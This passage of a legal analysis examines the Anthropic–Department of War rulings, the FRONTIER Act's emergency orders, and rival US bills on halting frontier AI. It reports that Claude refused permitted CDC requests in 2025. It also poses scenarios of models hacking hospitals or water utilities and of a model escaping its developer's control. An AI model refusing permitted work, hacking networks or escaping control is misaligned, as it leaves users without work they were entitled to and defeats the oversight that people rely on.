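The government's lawyer made his strongest argument at a July hearing before Lin. According to Parloff's *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), he said the military can take a rifle apart to check it but cannot do the same with a frontier model, so it has to trust the developer, and each new version could contain an undisclosed restriction. He cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused permitted requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

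Anthropic's lawyer answered that every frontier model is opaque and a real saboteur would have agreed to anything and kept quiet. The disease-control incident is also weaker evidence than it sounds because that agency was using the commercial version of Claude and Anthropic fixed the problem.

Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military customer faces when its supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer also filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. The uncertainty is a good reason to change suppliers, which Lin allowed, but it does not justify a boycott by companies that never put Claude in a weapon.

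Judges owe officials deference on national security because officials know more about the threats and are accountable for mistakes. Lin agreed but found nothing in the record to defer to, because the government had no specific reason to think Anthropic would secretly alter a model. The D.C. Circuit found "ample support" because it asked instead whether open restrictions could make Claude unreliable. Two courts may both defer to officials' predictions and still disagree about which prediction the statute requires.

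### Refusing a license under the example statute

Suppose a developer's chief executive criticizes the administration before Congress, and a month later the Commerce Department refuses the company a training license but grants licenses to three competitors with similar test results. The developer could bring a retaliation claim. In *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), a college had declined to renew the contract of a professor who criticized its governing board. The Supreme Court held that the government may not deny a benefit because of someone's speech, even if the person has no right to the benefit.

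The department's best defense would be a record made before the testimony; a memo written after the decision would help much less. If its testers had already reported that the company's last model could take over a water utility's network and that no competitor's model could, the department could show that it would have refused even without the testimony.

Due process differs because it depends on what the developer already has. Mark and Scher draw attention to when an entitlement attaches. A company holding a license that officials may withdraw only for stated reasons has a protected interest in keeping it. It is uncertain whether an applicant has a protected interest in getting one. In *Lyng v. Payne* (1986), the Supreme Court noted that it had never held that applicants for benefits have such an interest. A developer could reply that the example statute lets the department refuse a license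 only after finding an unreasonable risk, so any other applicant is entitled to approval. The government would answer that "unreasonable" gives officials too much discretion to create an entitlement.

If a court did find a protected interest, the *Mathews* factors would favor a written exchange before refusal. The developer might have billions of dollars committed to the run. Officials can easily make mistakes when predicting what an untrained model will do, and the developer knows the training plan better than they do. Asking for a reply would put little burden on the department, because the run poses no danger before it starts. The department could send its concerns by day 45, receive an answer by day 60 and still decide within the 90 days.

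### Halting a run that has already begun

The example statute includes no separate power to revoke a license, but its 180-day halt works like a suspension. The developer's interest is stronger here, since it already has permission and has spent money relying on it. In the earlier illustration of a $10 billion cluster, six months of lost use cost between $0.3 billion and $1 billion, depending on whether the chips could do other work.

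The government's interest may be stronger too. If a partly trained model is breaking into hospital networks, the department should be able to stop the training run at once and hear the company afterward. The Supreme Court allowed this sequence in *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), after officials suspended a horse trainer whose horse had failed a drug test. But it required a prompt hearing afterward, because the trainer might otherwise serve the whole suspension before being heard. A developer that waited five months for a hearing on a six-month halt would have the same complaint.

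The department should give notice before acting unless there is an emergency. Administrative law already requires notice before an agency suspends or revokes a license, except in cases of willful violation or when public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. Officials could cite the safety exception in almost every AI case, so Congress should require them to state the specific facts that make delay dangerous. Permanent revocation would need a fuller hearing than a temporary halt, because the developer could not recover the lost run later.

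### What the rulings leave open about general rules

Neither court considered a rule that applies to every developer. Lin protected ordinary public argument by Anthropic and its chief executive. She did not decide whether training a model, or building restrictions into it, is speech, and she declined to rule on Anthropic's separate claims of viewpoint discrimination.

A general rule also requires much less individual procedure. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), Colorado raised the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40% without hearing each owner. The Supreme Court allowed it, reasoning that when a rule affects many people, they are protected by their power over those who make it. Congress could therefore set a threshold of 10^27 operations, or pause all training runs above it, without giving each developer a hearing. Only a few companies train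 at that scale, so one of them might object that the rule singles it out. That objection should fail if the rule depends on the size of the run, but succeed if officials set the threshold by judging one company's conduct.

Retaliation would also be harder to prove, because in *O'Brien*, the draft-card case, the Supreme Court would not treat legislators' possible motives as grounds for striking down an otherwise valid statute. A law that named Anthropic and barred it from training would instead raise a question under the ban on bills of attainder, which applies if the law punishes the company. The appeals court in the TikTok case rejected a bill-of-attainder claim because it saw the law as preventing future harm, not as punishment. Congress could make the same defense of a law against one developer, but insults like those in the February posts would make it much less convincing.

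## The FRONTIER Act and rival bills: how current proposals would fare

Both rulings on the Anthropic designations interpreted procurement laws that Congress wrote before frontier models existed. Members of Congress have since proposed laws for the models themselves. They had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The main proposal for stopping a dangerous model is the *FRONTIER Act*, H.R. 9925 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's training, release or internal use in an emergency.

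### The bill after the midterm elections

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft on June 4. They then split it into separate bills so each could go to the committee responsible for its subject (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). They introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, and the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

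The elections on November 3 gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a rewritten bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Until Trahan publishes the full text, only the July version's legal details can be assessed.

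The two versions treat state law differently. The July text would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers over risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets. The rewrite would let states keep laws that are more protective than the federal one. Congress may choose either approach. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot dictate what laws states pass, but can override state law by regulating private parties itself, as the FRONTIER Act does.

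Any bill that has not passed by the end of this Congress on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced. President Trump could also veto a bill passed by the new Congress. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a united Democratic Party would still need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

### Three tiers of developer

The July text groups developers into tiers by how much they earn and spend, and each higher tier adds duties to those of the tiers below it.

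| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model it releases; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register |
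| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years | Hire a licensed outside verifier |

The bill's threshold of 10^26 operations is a tenth of the one in the example statute. The Commerce Department could raise it by regulation but not lower it, which protects the bill from the complaint that officials decide who must obey it. But if better training methods made smaller runs dangerous, the resulting models would not be covered until Congress changed the law.

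Under the bill's registration rule, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current registration on file, and a violation costs $10,000 a day. This resembles a license to train, but the bill gives officials no ground for refusing a complete form, which requires only names, addresses, major owners and contacts. Officials would therefore lack the open-ended discretion that troubled Judge Fletcher in the encryption cases.

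The bill licenses only the outside verifiers. They check whether a company's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises this design because it avoids writing detailed technical standards into law. But the standard is flexible enough that two competent verifiers could weigh a medical breakthrough against a small chance of a pandemic and reach opposite conclusions.

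A developer would have a weak argument that Congress had handed public power to private firms, because a verifier can recommend changes but cannot order them. This part of the bill penalizes companies for refusing access or failing to file reports, but not for merely rejecting a verifier's advice. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary decides what to do.

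The verifiers would get their licenses from a new under secretary for AI security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint without a Senate vote. The Constitution allows such appointments only for "inferior" officers. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that patent judges appointed in the same way could not make decisions that no superior could review. A verifier that lost its license could cite that case. But in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Court upheld the appointment of a health panel largely because a cabinet secretary could remove its members at will and review their work. The FRONTIER Act does not protect the under secretary from removal. Congress could settle the question of review by letting the commerce secretary review each licensing decision.

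### Duties to publish and the AB 2013 ruling

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government may require a business to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about what it sells if the requirement reasonably serves a legitimate purpose and is not unduly burdensome. Courts examine other compelled statements more strictly.

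California's AB 2013 tests how far that rule extends to AI. It requires developers of generative systems to post a summary of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. Elon Musk's xAI sued, arguing that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal trial judge in California refused to block the law while the case continued. He thought customers could use the information to evaluate models, and he saw no attempt to influence the models' output. He accepted that details of a dataset could be a trade secret, but said xAI had not shown that its own data was distinctive.

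The ruling is preliminary and rested partly on what xAI failed to describe, but it helps the government defend the factual parts of the reports the FRONTIER Act requires, such as a model's release date, the languages it supports and its test results. A takings claim against the Act would be weaker than xAI's, because the Act lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish and AB 2013 has no such exception.

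A safety plan requires a developer to give its judgment, as well as facts, about when its model could cause a catastrophe, how it assesses that, and how it decides whether to release the model. Two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024 show the First Amendment risk of such a requirement. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define hate speech and extremism. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it reached the same conclusion about making companies assess and reduce the risk that children would see harmful material online. The court applied strict scrutiny in both cases because the state was requiring companies to give opinions about speech.

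The plans required by the FRONTIER Act mostly concern what a product can do. A plan for stopping a model from attacking a power grid doesn't require the company to take a side on which opinions are hateful, and the company chooses its own risk thresholds and wording. The plans most resemble *NetChoice* when they cover answers that help someone build a weapon, because the developer must then assess the danger of text. Even there, the bill excludes information that is already publicly accessible. I expect most of the publication duties to survive. The duty to publish a justification within 30 days of any major change to the plan is the most vulnerable, because the developer must give reasons rather than facts.

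If a court struck down a duty to publish, Congress could require the same facts in a confidential filing, as the bill already does for incident reports. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. The July text lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident confidentially, but it gives employees no equivalent way to report that a company is ignoring its own plan.

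### Emergency orders under section 8

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act lets the commerce secretary restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, by carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

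These terms are more precise than "unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm" and should satisfy the current nondelegation test. But the definition of "imminent" is faulty because it describes when the risk exists rather than when the harm would happen. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of harm. If a model had a one in 100 chance of helping somebody make a pathogen during the next ten years, that risk would be present today, so the secretary could treat it as an emergency. Congress could correct this by requiring that the harm itself be likely to occur before an ordinary proceeding could finish.

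The secretary begins with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary explains in writing why there is no time. If the developer waits until day 10, the deadline, to request a hearing, the secretary has until day 40 to decide. The provisional order ends by day 45. A final order issued just before then would last another 90 days, until about day 135, and the secretary could renew it every 90 days with a new finding each time.

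The hearing rules require the secretary to show the developer "all information" behind the order, whereas Judge Lin required officials to show Anthropic only the unclassified evidence. The secretary must also prove that adequate evidence supports the order, but the secretary who issued the order also decides whether it was justified. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court similarly allowed a state medical board to both investigate and judge a doctor, unless the doctor could show actual bias or an unacceptable danger of it. A developer could show bias more easily if the secretary had insulted it on social media.

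Compensation is unlikely to be an obstacle. For the $10 billion cluster in the earlier example, 135 days would cost the owner about $200 million, or 2% of the price, if the chips could do other work.

### The gap in court review

After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C. The judge must set a schedule within ten days and can set the order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. This improves on export control law, under which a court can hardly review the evidence.

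No court may review a provisional order until a final order exists, except to hear a claim that section 8, or the secretary's structure or authority, violates the Constitution. If the secretary shut down a model for 40 days, compared with the 18 days that the June export order lasted, and then withdrew the provisional order, no judge would ever decide whether the evidence had supported it.

Meanwhile, the attorney general could ask the same court to enforce the provisional order. Under the bill, the judge "shall" grant an injunction once the government shows that the company has violated the order or is about to. A willful violation can bring ten years in prison. The judge would have to enforce the order without being allowed to examine the reasons for it. The government would rely on *Yakus v. United States* (1944), in which the Supreme Court let Congress bar defendants from challenging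 wartime price controls at their criminal trials. But those defendants had been able to challenge the controls in a special court, while a developer whose provisional order lapsed would have had no chance to challenge it in any court.

This gap is the weakest part of the bill, and a due process challenge to it has a fair chance of succeeding. A claim that the secretary acted in retaliation for criticism does not clearly fall within the exception either, although under *Webster v. Doe* courts would probably read the exception to cover it. Congress could solve both problems by letting a judge review a provisional order within, say, two weeks.

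The penalties are better designed. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people accused of securities fraud are entitled to a jury when an agency seeks civil penalties. Under the FRONTIER Act, the attorney general would have to sue in an ordinary court for the penalty of up to $10 million a day, and the Commerce Department could not impose it by itself.

### Closing off other routes to a halt

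The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues that existing powers over frontier AI give the affected company no due process and that Congress should replace them as soon as possible. Section 8 would do much of that by becoming the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A president who then ordered a pause under the Defense Production Act for that reason would be acting against the will of Congress, the situation in which Justice Jackson thought presidential power weakest.

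The rule covers some informal pressure because it applies to "any action" with the purpose or effect of restricting a model. A developer could argue that an official's phone call urging it to delay a release was such an action, but proving what the official said, and why, would be harder.

The words "on the ground that" leave a way around the rule. In June, Lutnick justified his letter to Anthropic partly by citing the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. A future secretary could give the same reason and claim that section 8 did not apply. The developer would then have to show that fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of the secretary's motive.

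### A judge's order instead of an agency's

Anthropic has proposed a draft law under which a federal judge could suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds are almost the same, so the most important difference between the proposals is who decides.

Congress can give judges this kind of work. Under the Taft-Hartley Act, the president can ask a court to stop a strike that endangers national health or safety. In *United Steelworkers v. United States* (1959), the Supreme Court rejected the union's argument that this was not a job for judges and upheld an injunction against a nationwide steel strike. A judge hearing evidence that a model is about to disable hospital networks would be doing something similar.

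Requiring an order from a judge avoids several of the objections to an order from an agency. The government would have to start the case and present its evidence, which is close to what *Freedman* requires of a censor. The developer would ordinarily be heard before the judge issued an order. Federal judges also serve for life, and the president cannot fire them. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress can no longer protect the members of a licensing commission from being fired by the president.

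Relying on a judge would sacrifice speed and expertise. Judges couldn't test a model themselves, so they would depend on what the two sides' experts claimed about a model that few outsiders had tested. They also couldn't act if the administration chose not to bring a case. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this design, since two cabinet secretaries issued orders against it in 2026. That interest is a reason to read its draft carefully, but it doesn't weaken the legal argument.

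Congress could combine the two approaches by letting the secretary stop a model at once for 14 days, after which the restriction would end unless a judge extended it. This would allow a quick response to a model that was attacking hospitals while keeping the period without judicial review short. Federal courts already apply a similar limit to restraining orders issued without notice to the other side.

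### Testing before release

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley (R-Mo.) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Conn.), would apply at a later stage. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes it as requiring the most powerful developers to submit their models for government testing before putting them on the market. The Energy Department would run the program, and a computing threshold would determine which models it covered.

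A limit on release can rest on better evidence than a limit on training, because officials can test a finished model. If they want to know whether it can take over a water utility, they can give it a copy of the utility's network and see what it does. Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could also stop "development", but would have to show that the training itself posed a present or impending danger. That would be feasible if a partly trained model were already breaking into other computers, but very difficult on the first day of a training run, when the model can do almost nothing.

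The free speech claim is strongest for a university laboratory that publishes weights for other researchers. If the Energy Department could test for as long as it liked, the laboratory would be in much the same position as Bernstein when he asked to publish his encryption code. A fixed testing period would make the rule far easier to defend, particularly if the laboratory could publish once the period ended.

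Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, has proposed requiring government review of models, which is voluntary under Executive Order 14409. The legal risk depends on whether reviewers could block a model's release. A duty to let officials examine a model is mainly a demand for information, and the company's best objection would concern its trade secrets. If reviewers could also forbid the release, the proposal would create a licensing requirement and would need clear standards, a deadline and prompt access to a judge.

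The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to build in a way to shut a model down. This duty resembles a requirement to put an emergency brake on a train, and it should be valid for a model that runs on the company's own machines. A power for officials to use the switch would need findings and hearings like those in section 8. But nobody can switch off a model whose weights are on thousands of other people's computers. If Congress applied the duty to every frontier model, it would in effect ban the release of weights, and researchers who publish them would have a serious First Amendment claim.

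The table below compares the proposals with the most definite terms to the example statute. The last column gives the constitutional claim most likely to succeed against each one.

| Proposal | What it restricts | Who decides | Standard | Deadline | Court review | Best claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | One developer's training, release or internal use | Commerce secretary | Preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Ends within 45 days | Constitutional claims only, until a final order | Due process, because no judge may ever see the evidence |
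| FRONTIER Act, final order | The same | Commerce secretary | Written finding of the same risk | 90 days, renewable | Trial court in Washington, D.C. | Free speech, if the order blocks a release of weights |
| Anthropic's draft | A dangerous model | Federal judge | Imminent risk of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Depends on the court's pace | A judge decides from the start | Free speech, if the order blocks a release of weights |
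| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Release of models above a computing threshold | Energy Department runs the tests | Mandatory testing | Before release | Ordinary suit against an agency | Free speech, if testing delays publication indefinitely |
| Example statute | Training runs above 10^27 operations | Commerce Department | Unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm | 90 days to decide; 180-day halt | Ordinary suit against an agency | Due process, if a halt comes without a prompt hearing |

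### Stopping training outright

Some politicians want to go further. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports emerging bipartisan support for measures that include a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. William Lawrence, a Democrat newly elected to the House from Michigan, has called for a pause on AI development. The business group Leadership Now Project has a narrower plan for the new Congress, which according to Lau and colleagues would let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

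A ban on superintelligence would have to specify in advance what developers may not do, because due process forbids punishing people under a law too vague to follow. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that made judges estimate the risk posed by an imagined typical version of a crime. The Court added that laws applying a risk standard to a person's actual conduct are generally valid. An emergency order about one existing model falls into this generally valid category. A ban on training any model that turns out to be superintelligent is closer to the law in *Johnson*, since the developer would have to predict the abilities of a model that did not yet exist. Congress could avoid the problem by banning training runs above a stated number of operations, or by requiring developers to stop when a model passes a specified test during training.

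Section 8 could not easily substitute for such a ban. To stop the whole industry, the secretary would have to make a separate finding about each developer's models and repeat it about four times a year. A finding that one company's model can attack power grids would not justify an order against a competitor whose model cannot. The FRONTIER Act would make it easier to stop a single dangerous model, but because section 8 would also displace other federal powers to act on the same ground, it would be harder for a president to pause all models.
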